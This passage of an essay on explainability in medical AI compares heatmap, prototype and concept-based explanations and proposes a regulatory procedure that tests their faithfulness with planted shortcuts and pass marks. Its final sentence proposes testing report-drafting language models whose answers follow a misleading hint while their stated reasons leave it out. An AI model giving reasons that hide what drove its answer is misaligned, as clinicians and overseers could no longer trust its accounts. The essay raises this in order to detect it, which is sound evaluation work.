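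Drug trials may also generalise better, because the human body is much the same from one hospital to the next, whereas a model can depend on a hospital's scanners or markers. Testing at more hospitals would reduce this risk but not remove it, because a shortcut may work at all of them.

Judging clinical AI by its performance also requires more evidence than regulators usually get. Babic and colleagues note that most AI devices reached the US market through the 510(k) route, usually without a clinical trial. They advise regulators to ask for more trials as well as to stop asking for explanations.

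### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, agrees that post-hoc explanations are unreliable but draws a different conclusion. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched a black box perfectly would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the black box. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

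This argument works best against explanations meant to imitate the whole model. A heatmap used only to show that the score depends on a certain region could be accurate, even though it leaves out almost everything else. In Markus and colleagues' terms, Rudin shows that a simple explanation of a complex model must be incomplete, but it could still be sound.

Rudin's alternative is to restrict the model so that people can follow it. For health records, a developer might look for a short list of rules or a points score that minimises:

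share of patients misclassified + λ × number of rules or terms

Here λ is the amount of accuracy the developer would give up to make the model one term shorter. If λ is 0.01, the model includes a term only if it lowers the error rate by more than 1 percentage point. A doctor can do the resulting calculation by hand, so it needs no separate explanation.

A readable model can reveal dangers that an accuracy test would miss. Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a neural network predicting deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma than for other patients. More of the asthma patients survived because hospitals typically sent them straight to intensive care. The team preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and adjust the weight given to asthma.

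A defender of black boxes can rightly reply that the network correctly predicted who would die under standard care, and that hospitals should not use it to decide who needs that care. But a test on past patients would have made the network look safe for both uses. A doctor looking at a points-based score could have seen the problem immediately.

### Prototypes and concepts

Nobody can write a short list of rules for interpreting pixels, so researchers have tried to design image networks whose reasoning people can follow. A prototype network bases its answer on how closely parts of a new image resemble parts of training images. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends using real patients as prototypes where possible, so a clinician can look up the matching patient's record.

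Barnett, Schwartz and colleagues (2021), in *IAIA-BL*, a team that includes Rudin, built one for breast masses on mammograms. It judges whether the edge of a mass is spiky, blurred or clearly defined, which radiologists also consider when deciding on a biopsy. It works in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn the image into a 14 × 14 grid, with a list of 512 numbers for each cell.
2. The network measures the squared distance d between each cell's list and each of 11 stored prototypes, which come from training images.
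3. It turns each distance into a similarity, log[(d + 1)/(d + ε)], where ε is a very small number, and averages the nine highest similarities for each prototype.
4. It uses a weighted sum of these averages to score each type of edge, and then calculates the risk of cancer from the edge scores.

If ε is 0.0001, a cell identical to the prototype has a similarity of 9.2, a cell at a distance of 1 has a similarity of about 0.7, and a cell at a distance of 9 has a similarity of about 0.1. The radiologist sees the matching parts of both images and their similarity score. Barnett and colleagues describe this explanation as "guaranteed to match model reasoning", and Rudin calls such explanations the model's "actual computations".

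The guarantee is limited because the similarity scores determine the answer but may reflect features other than those the radiologist sees. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this with prototype networks that identify birds. They trained the networks on images in which half the species had been compressed, as might happen when data come from different sources. When they replaced a compressed photograph with an uncompressed copy, the similarity scores dropped sharply. The network had been relying partly on traces of compression, although its explanation showed only two similar-looking birds.

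This was in effect a planted-shortcut test, and the explanation did not reveal the shortcut. A mammogram network's explanations could likewise miss a reliance on compression if one hospital compressed its images and also supplied most of the cancer cases. Rudin suggests that an interpretable model would have revealed a network's reliance on the word "portable" in X-rays. A prototype network might well reveal reliance on a visible word, but probably not on compression.

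The highlighted region can also be misleading, because each cell in the grid draws on a wider area of the image than the box shown to the user. Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, altered only the pixels outside the box and measured how much the similarity inside it fell. In one example it fell by 75%. They chose the alterations to cause the largest possible fall, so ordinary images may show a smaller effect. Training the networks to give the same similarities when the rest of the image was hidden reduced the problem but took about 40% longer.

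Barnett and colleagues corrected an earlier version of the mammogram network that was accurate but relied on irrelevant parts of the image. They had a radiologist mark the relevant areas on 30 images and penalised the network for matching prototypes anywhere else. The highlights moved to the lesion, which made the explanations more plausible. But feature-map cells at the lesion can carry information from their surroundings, so this does not prove that the network stopped using the surroundings.

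A concept-based model scores features that doctors have names for and calculates the diagnosis from those scores. The melanoma AI in the 2024 experiment by Chanda and colleagues works roughly this way. A clinician who disagrees with a score can correct it and see whether the diagnosis changes.

Such models can fail through leakage, where a concept score carries information about something other than the concept. Suppose a model gives irregular moles a score of 0.9 if the photograph comes from a cancer clinic and 0.7 if it comes from a GP. A dermatologist would read both scores as "irregular border", but the next stage of the model could use the difference to infer where the photograph came from. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) gives the example of a model whose concepts cover only a local biopsy. If the outcome also depends on whether the cancer has spread, the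 model may learn to encode information about the spread in its biopsy scores.

In *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that some leakage, where concept scores carry information beyond the concepts themselves, is benign and often necessary for accuracy, because a list of concepts rarely covers everything relevant. This reasonably defends the model as a predictor. But a clinician who takes the scores as the full reason for a diagnosis would still be mistaken, so the manufacturer should at least disclose the leakage.

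Researchers seldom check for these failures. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 101 papers on prototypes in medical imaging. Only 26 offered explicit explanations based on image parts or past cases, and only four of those tested whether the explanations were faithful.

*Beyond $L_2$* (2026) develops one possible remedy, a way to find minimal sets of prototypes that guarantee a network's prediction. A radiologist would then know that the prototypes shown were enough to produce the prediction, but not whether the network had matched them by their image compression.

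### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She argues that limited data usually allow many different models to perform about equally well, and that a large enough collection probably includes one people can follow. This is a good reason to look for such a model, but it does not prove that one exists for a given disease.

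For health records, there is less disagreement than the word "myth" suggests. Babic and colleagues accept that simple models can do as well as complex ones when the data consist of a few meaningful measurements. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that was as accurate as the best alternatives.

The dispute is mainly about images, where the evidence is mixed. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (2025) reports that uninterpretable models typically perform best. *Interpretable Mammographic Image Classification using Case-Based Reasoning and Deep Learning* (2021), by Barnett and colleagues, reports no loss of accuracy when an interpretable network classified the edges of masses. However, the test used only 78 images, and the network's accuracy was 83%, with an interval from 75% to 92%, so the test could easily have missed a difference of a few points. In predicting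 cancer, the network had an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.91 for radiologists, but the intervals for the two AUCs overlap, and the network could use only the edge of the mass.

Making explanations more reliable can reduce a model's accuracy. When Hoffmann and colleagues changed the training of their prototype networks to make them more robust, accuracy fell.

Small losses in accuracy matter in screening. If 600 of 100,000 women have breast cancer, a readable model that detects 89% of cancers misses six more women than a less readable one that detects 90%. Someone who prefers the readable model has to show that it prevents at least as much harm in other ways, for example by exposing a shortcut before another hospital adopts the model.

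Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Regulators would struggle to apply this rule in imaging, because a small study can make two models look equally accurate when they are not. Rudin's weaker proposal seems more practical. It would require companies selling black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would produce the evidence this debate lacks.

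### Reasons for patients and doctors

Some arguments for explanation do not depend on accuracy. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software gives a lung nodule an 87% probability of cancer and displays a heatmap. The patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, and the radiologist cannot answer.

In *Beyond Explainability* (2026), Hackstadt, a student intern at Santa Clara University's ethics centre, argues that a patient cannot give fully informed consent if the doctor cannot explain how the model reached its prediction. By that standard, patients could not give fully informed consent to many ordinary treatments whose mechanisms are not well understood, including lithium. Patients need to know a treatment's risks and the alternatives, but usually not how it works.

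Much of the information that supporters of this view want patients to receive is about the product. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how confident it is, where it performs poorly and what other options they have. *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* cites a similar reading of the GDPR, in which an explanation covers how developers collected the data, which features the model uses and what effects to expect. A hospital could provide nearly all of this for a device that shows only a score.

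Doctors have a stronger claim to an explanation. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI becomes more accurate than doctors, doctors will have a prima facie obligation to align their verdicts with it. A doctor would then have to defend a decision to the patient without knowing the reason for it. Error rates could justify trusting the system in general, but they would not help the doctor recognise a patient for whom it is wrong.

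The case for requiring explanations is strongest when someone wants to contest a decision. Babic and colleagues imagine an AI that ranks patients for a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model there even if it were less accurate, because a fair procedure requires clear reasons set in advance. *“Just” accuracy?* likewise argues that fairness demands explainability when hospitals allocate scarce resources. The stated reason also has to be the real one. If the model ranked a patient low because of a missed appointment but the hospital blamed a kidney test, the patient would challenge the test result instead of the use of the missed appointment.

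Liability raises the same problem. After a missed cancer, a patient's lawyer may want to know whether the model, the hospital's data or the doctor was at fault. Babic and colleagues warn that a post-hoc explanation can make this harder to establish, since it only approximates what the model did. An investigator would learn more by running the same version of the model on altered copies of the scan.

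EU law gives patients a narrower right to explanations than these arguments support. Ankolekar treats the AI Act as a basis for demanding explanations, although the right to an explanation in Article 86 does not cover most diagnostic devices. Ankolekar also identifies a paradox in the GDPR, in which having a doctor make the final decision protects the patient but can remove the patient's right to an explanation, because the decision is no longer fully automated.

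Ankolekar would judge explanations by whether patients can use them, and suggests that developers test this with patients. Such tests are worth doing because between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with health information. But like usability tests with clinicians, they do not show whether the explanation is true.

### Untested explanations have no defenders

Babic and colleagues object that post-hoc explanations give users false confidence, and Rudin objects that they misdescribe the model. For anyone who believes that patients have a right to reasons, giving a false one is worse than admitting that nobody knows the reason. Hackstadt argues that a deceptive explanation violates the patient's autonomy. Even Cinà and colleagues, who defend research on explanations, accept that current methods can mislead and advise using a readable model whenever possible.

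A rule requiring manufacturers to test any explanation they display would therefore be compatible with all three views. It would not require every device to provide an explanation, a requirement Babic and colleagues oppose, and it would apply to prototype networks as well as heatmaps. Becker's 2021 article *Building Trust Through Transparency?* adds a practical reason to give this work to regulators. A doctor has little time to investigate a recommendation on the screen, whereas the FDA can examine the data and test results.

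The wider disagreement depends partly on evidence that researchers could collect. Supporters of the performance view would have good reason to reconsider if faithful explanations helped clinicians catch errors they missed with the score alone, or if well-validated devices kept failing at new hospitals because of shortcuts that tests of the model would have revealed. Rudin's case for replacing black boxes in imaging would weaken if large comparisons showed that the best interpretable models missed more disease, or that making their explanations faithful required a substantial loss of accuracy.

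Accuracy figures cannot settle whether patients have a right to an explanation, but experiments could show how much an explanation helps them decide. If patients who were told only the error rates, limitations and alternatives made decisions as well as those who also received a faithful explanation, that information would probably be enough for consent. It would still not be enough for a patient who wanted to challenge a low place in the queue for dialysis.

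## How a regulator could check faithfulness

A regulator that wanted manufacturers to test the explanations they display could start from the 2025 framework by Lago and colleagues at the FDA, which is the closest thing to a ready-made procedure. But the framework sets no pass marks, and its order of tests could screen out the heatmaps that show a model relying on a shortcut. The procedure below reorders the tests, adds parts from other research, and borrows from how the FDA regulates flu tests.

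### The FDA staff framework

Lago and colleagues want every explanation method to come with a scorecard. The descriptive part covers the method and its software, the intended users and task, when the method is known to mislead, and how the developer validated it. The quantitative part reports consistency, plausibility, faithfulness and usefulness, tested in that order.

The team tried those three measurements on 150 mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The images were synthetic, so the researchers knew exactly where each lesion was. Their detector was trained on lesions with a radius of 7 mm in fatty breasts. It separated those cases perfectly, so they tested it on 5 mm lesions to make the task harder.

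Lago and colleagues compared two heatmap methods. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network one at a time and measures how much each contributes to the output. Eigen CAM highlights the dominant pattern in the network's internal grids. Ablation CAM's maps matched the lesions' true positions better. To measure faithfulness, the team randomised layers of the network or masked the brightest region of the heatmap, then checked the new heatmap and the model's accuracy. Masking the brightest region on Ablation CAM's map reduced accuracy, while masking the brightest region on Eigen CAM's map had little effect. The team concluded that Ablation CAM was more faithful.

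One of their examples is harder to accept. After they masked the region that the heatmap marked brightest, the model's prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher faithfulness. But if the prediction stays the same without the supposedly most important region, the original heatmap was probably wrong about what mattered, even if the new one is different.

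Lago and colleagues set no pass marks in the framework, leaving developers to define and justify thresholds for each application. They did not test usefulness in the case study.

A bigger problem is that the plausibility test comes before the faithfulness test. Studies with clinicians are expensive, which is part of the reason for this order, but a developer can check both properties on the same stored images, so testing plausibility first saves no clinician's time. Lago and colleagues also argue that an implausible explanation may lack insight "regardless of its connection to the model's internal mechanisms", but their own example of a heatmap that correctly reveals a classifier's reliance on background information suggests otherwise.

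A regulator should therefore test faithfulness first, and count a faithful map that misses the lesion against the model.

### State what the explanation claims

The manufacturer would begin by writing down what its explanation is supposed to show, precisely enough for a test to contradict it. This follows from the argument by Shanklin and colleagues that faithfulness criteria conflict because a heatmap comes without a stated claim. Each of the three likely claims has a result that would contradict it:

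| Claim | Result that would contradict it |
|---|---|
| The score depends on the highlighted region | Covering the region barely changes the score |
| The highlighted region is enough to produce the score | The score collapses when everything else is hidden |
| Brighter regions have more influence | Covering a dim region changes the score more than covering a bright one |

Shanklin and colleagues illustrate what can go wrong using a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing which reasons to give for refusing a loan. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. A missed payment raises it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The bank's method, a relative of SHAP, splits the 4 into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payment and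 the inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would have lowered the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The method divides up the score correctly, but the notice is a poor guide to which change would help most. A list of weighted inputs for a sepsis model could mislead a doctor in the same way.

One new suggestion is that a regulator could require any explanation of a diagnosis to identify, at a minimum, something the score depends on. An explanation that does not do this cannot warn anyone about a shortcut. The requirement would stop manufacturers from picking whichever claim their heatmap happens to satisfy.

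The tester can also use the claim to decide what should replace a hidden region. For loans, Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with someone who only just qualified. By analogy, a tester could replace a suspected lesion with normal tissue, or a hospital marker with plain background, instead of covering either with a black patch.

### Fix the method before testing it

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) argues that manufacturers should name their heatmap method in regulatory submissions and revalidate the product if they change the method. Elangovan and Ting trained three networks to sort chest X-rays into five categories and compared each network's heatmaps at an early and a late stage of training. They used only the 2,430 X-rays that all three networks classified correctly at both stages. The table shows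 how much the highlighted areas overlapped between the stages, where 1 means they were identical.

| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

InceptionV3 had the most stable heatmaps with LayerCAM, but DenseNet201 had the most stable ones with Grad-CAM++. All three networks ended with an AUC above 0.99, so this difference could not be detected from their accuracy. For COVID-19 scans, switching methods reduced InceptionV3's overlap from 0.720 to 0.404. If a manufacturer validated its product with one method and later switched to the other, clinicians would see untested heatmaps.

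These figures measure stability, which is weak evidence about faithfulness. The networks improved between the two stages, so faithful heatmaps may have had to change. Elangovan and Ting also want developers to prefer networks whose explanations are stable under several methods. A regulator has less reason to care about this, because clinicians will see explanations from only one method. The regulator should also fix that method's settings, including the layer the heatmap comes from and the cut-off for colouring a pixel.

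### Test the product itself

A laboratory would next test the model the manufacturer intends to sell. Most of these tests are in the framework by Lago and colleagues. The laboratory would run a deletion test, using random patches of the same size for comparison, and a randomisation test if it had access to the weights.

To test consistency, the laboratory would rotate the scan slightly or add a little noise, then record the changes in both the score and the heatmap. This small change to the framework avoids blaming the heatmap when the model itself is unstable.

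None of these tests provides a correct heatmap to compare against, so a regulator should base the pass mark mainly on results from copies of the model with planted shortcuts.

### Plant shortcuts in copies of the model

Most of the method comes from 2022 experiments in which Adebayo and colleagues planted shortcuts in training data. In one experiment, they put a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to classify bone age. To check that the network had learned the shortcut, they added the tag to X-rays it had placed in other categories and counted how often the classification changed to "pre-puberty".

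Researchers treated a network as relying on a shortcut if its answer changed in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if the figure was below 10% for every shortcut and category tested. A regulator could adopt both cut-offs unchanged. Without such a check, a laboratory might fail a heatmap for not showing a tag that the network never used.

The copies should resemble the product as closely as possible. The manufacturer could train them with its own code and data after the laboratory's software had added the cues. Or the laboratory could briefly continue training the finished model on marked scans, which would be cheaper. The cues should include things that have misled real models, such as chest drains and traces of portable scanners, as well as text tags and blur.

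### Use clean models to measure false alarms

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, used photographs of cats and dogs to test whether heatmaps highlight a mark just because it is conspicuous. They trained some networks on photographs with watermarks on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, some on photographs with watermarks on half of the dogs and half of the cats, and some on photographs without watermarks.

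The networks trained on the uneven photographs learned the shortcut. Their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals. But heatmaps from five methods gave the watermark about twice the average importance regardless of which photographs the networks were trained on. Whether the test photograph had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in that importance, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been a useful clue or equally common on both animals during training explained only 2% to 3%.

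Someone who examined only the networks with the shortcut would have credited all five methods with finding it. Clark and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM, and they used images of pets rather than X-rays, but the experiments by Adebayo and colleagues on hand X-rays support the same conclusion. This table shows how closely the heatmaps resembled an ideal map that highlighted only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

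| Method | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |

Guided Backpropagation was best at showing the tag in the faulty network, but it also highlighted the tag most in the normal one. On photographs of dogs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71).

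The best clean control is probably a network trained on scans in which the tag is equally common among sick and healthy patients, so that the tag is in its training data but doesn't help it predict illness. The tags should also sit away from the anatomy. If a translucent mark covers part of the lung, even a sound network may have to adjust for the mark to analyze the tissue beneath, and a faithful heatmap could rightly highlight the mark.

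### An illustrative pass mark

Suppose the laboratory prepares 200 scans with planted cues and confirms for each one that covering the cue lowers the copy's score more than covering any other patch of the same size. A heatmap counts as a hit if its brightest point falls on the cue. Researchers calculate the same hit rate for localisation evidence, but here the target is the patch that most affects the copy's score rather than the region a radiologist outlined.

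The regulator might require the heatmaps to reveal at least 90% of cues. Because 200 scans are only a sample, it should apply this to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval. The Wilson formula gives that figure:

lower bound = [p + z²/2n − z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of cues revealed, n is the number of cues and z is 1.96. If the heatmaps reveal 188 of 200 cues, p is 94% but the lower bound is 89.8%, so the product fails. With 189 the lower bound is 90.4%, and it passes. A smaller test demands a higher success rate:

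| Planted cues | Fewest that must be revealed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 100 | 96 | 96% |
| 200 | 189 | 94.5% |
| 400 | 372 | 93% |

The rule would have to specify which interval to use. These figures use the ordinary two-sided interval, but with a one-sided bound (z = 1.645), revealing 187 of 200 cues would be enough. Manufacturers would also want some margin, because a method that reveals 95% of cues in the long run would still fail a 200-cue test about 30% of the time.

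The test also needs a separate limit on false alarms. The laboratory could run the same 200 scans through the clean copies and require the upper end of the interval for the false alarm rate to be below 10%. A method with eleven false alarms would pass, with an upper bound of 9.6%, and one with twelve would fail. A method that highlights every conspicuous tag would reveal all 200 cues but exceed the false alarm limit.

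The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent, but they aren't if they all come from one network with one kind of tag. The laboratory should use several copies of the network and several kinds of cue, and report the results for each kind. Otherwise, a method could miss all 11 blurred scans in a set of 200 and still pass.

These numbers are illustrative, and a regulator would have to justify its own. But the approach has a precedent. In an order published in the Federal Register (2017), the FDA introduced minimum performance requirements for rapid flu tests, which had performed poorly in medical practice. As reproduced by LegalFix, the regulation requires at least 80% agreement with positive results from an accepted comparison method, and sets a minimum for the lower bound of the 95% confidence interval.

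### Who holds the cases

A regulator could also use the flu order as a model for organising the testing. Flu viruses change, so manufacturers must test their products against circulating strains every year. The FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention agreed to work together to provide all manufacturers with a panel of viruses. A common set of planted cues would similarly spare small companies from designing their own.

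The cues would have to stay secret, because a manufacturer that knew them could tune its heatmaps to highlight them. An independent laboratory could hold the cases, replace some of them each year, and score the heatmaps without knowing which copies contained a shortcut. It could also serve as the third-party judge that the American Medical Association wants.

The laboratory might also show some of the heatmaps to radiologists, since a highlighted cue is useful only if somebody notices it. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on a scale from 1 (definitely do not deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Among people who had not been told about the shortcut, the median rating of a faulty network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with one. The explanations may have made them warier, but did not lead them to reject the network. Fully testing usefulness would still require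 a reader study with an arm in which readers see the score without the heatmap.

### Retesting and labels

The manufacturer should repeat the tests on the product after every retraining, but would need new planted copies only if it changed the network's design, the explanation method or the sources of its training data. Elangovan and Ting suggest specifying the explanation method in the change-control plan, which could also include the retesting schedule.

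The June 2026 special controls for measurement software would allow this. The order that established them, FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026), treats users' misunderstanding of changes as a separate health risk and requires manufacturers to describe how they will inform users. For a product with heatmaps, each entry in the version history could include the latest faithfulness result.

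The label should also list what the tests did not cover. It could read, "The heatmap revealed 189 of 200 planted text tags and chest drains. The laboratory did not test blur or differences between scanners. A heatmap over the lung does not rule out a shortcut." Without the last sentence, a pass could make clinicians too trusting. Salih and colleagues call for standardised, "audit-ready" reporting on AI devices, and a published scorecard with these results would provide such reporting for explanations.

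### Existing powers and new rules

| Step | Origin | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Published idea; the minimum claim is new | FDA reviewers can ask; an obligation needs a new rule | Manufacturers must already justify their metrics; a minimum claim needs a new standard |
| Fix the method | Published; fixing the settings is new | Fits the required description of the algorithm | Fits the technical documentation |
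| Test the product | Mostly published | Draft guidance recommends "appropriate testing"; an obligation needs a special control | Notified bodies can run tests, but can get the weights only as a last resort |
| Planted copies and clean controls | Published in research; use in device review is new | Needs a special control | Notified bodies can ask for more tests, but manufacturers could object |
| Pass mark | New | Needs a special control | Needs a standard |
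| Secret, shared cases | New | Needs a programme and funding | Needs agreement among notified bodies |
| Retest after updates | Partly published | Fits change-control plans | Fits changes that the manufacturer planned in advance |
| State what was not tested | New for planted cues | Fits labelling rules on where a device may fail | Fits the duty to give complete and correct instructions |

In the United States, several parts of the procedure resemble what manufacturers already do for diagnoses. Performance tests on diagnostic software must follow protocols set in advance, according to AGORA's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, a summary in a database of AI rules. Labels for triage software must report test results with a measure of uncertainty and break them down by factors such as imaging equipment, according to the text in FindLaw's *Radiological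 computer aided triage and notification software*. The FDA would be extending these requirements to the explanations shown on the screen, which they do not yet cover.

A De Novo request for a new type of device is probably the quickest way to make the tests binding. Caption Health made one for its heart-measurement software in September 2022, and the FDA granted it in February 2023. If a manufacturer made a similar request for a product that displays reasons for its diagnoses, the FDA could list misleading explanations as a risk and write a control for that risk.

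Changing the rules for existing device types would take longer. For flu tests, an expert panel met in June 2013, the FDA published its proposal in May 2014, and the final order came in January 2017. Manufacturers with tests already on the market then had a year to comply.

In the European Union, a notified body could use parts of the procedure without new legislation once the AI Act's duties for devices start in August 2028. This has some support from Sovrano and colleagues, who read the Act as requiring technical documentation to describe a system's general behaviour before use. They therefore exclude methods such as LIME that explain only one case at a time. A planted-cue test would help provide this description, because it measures how a product's explanations behave over hundreds of cases.

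### Objections

Even with an agreed claim, two tests can give conflicting results. A heatmap might do well when the laboratory covers regions of the product's own scans but miss half of the planted cues. The regulator should see both results and give more weight to the planted-cue test, because in that test the laboratory knows what the model relied on. A stated purpose also does not settle every choice. In Shanklin and colleagues' loan example, the purpose supports a particular kind of comparison applicant but leaves open how to treat factors that act together. The regulator will have to make some judgement calls and should publish its reasons.

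The objection that planted shortcuts may not resemble real ones is harder to answer. A copy that changes its answer in 85% of cases when it sees a tag depends heavily on that tag, whereas a commercial model might use a faint scanner trace only when the other evidence is unclear. The laboratory could train more copies with weaker shortcuts and report how strong a shortcut has to be before the heatmap reveals it. Even then, a pass would apply only to the kinds of cue tested. A failure is more informative, because a method that misses a large text tag in the corner is unlikely to reveal anything subtler.

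Some manufacturers would respond by removing their heatmaps. This would be a loss where the heatmaps were faithful and helped clinicians, but if a heatmap misrepresents the model, clinicians are probably better off with a well-tested score alone. Boxes that are part of a product's answer could stay, because regulators can already test whether they are in the right place.

Some manufacturers might rename their heatmap an "attention aid" to avoid the faithfulness test. To prevent this, the rule should depend on what users take the display to mean. If a manufacturer says its heatmap does not explain the diagnosis, the regulator could require a usability study showing that clinicians understand this.

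The cost depends mostly on how many networks the laboratory has to train. Testing four kinds of cue, with two copies for each and an equal number of clean controls, would take 16 training runs, far fewer than the 200 that retraining after deletion can require. Briefly fine-tuning the finished model instead would lower the cost further. For an ordinary X-ray classifier, the cost seems modest compared with a reader study that pays a dozen specialists to read hundreds of cases.

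Retraining a large language model that drafts radiology reports would be much more expensive. The laboratory could instead test those products without retraining them, by giving them misleading hints, such as a referring doctor's mistaken diagnosis, and counting how often the answer follows the hint but the written reasons don't mention it.
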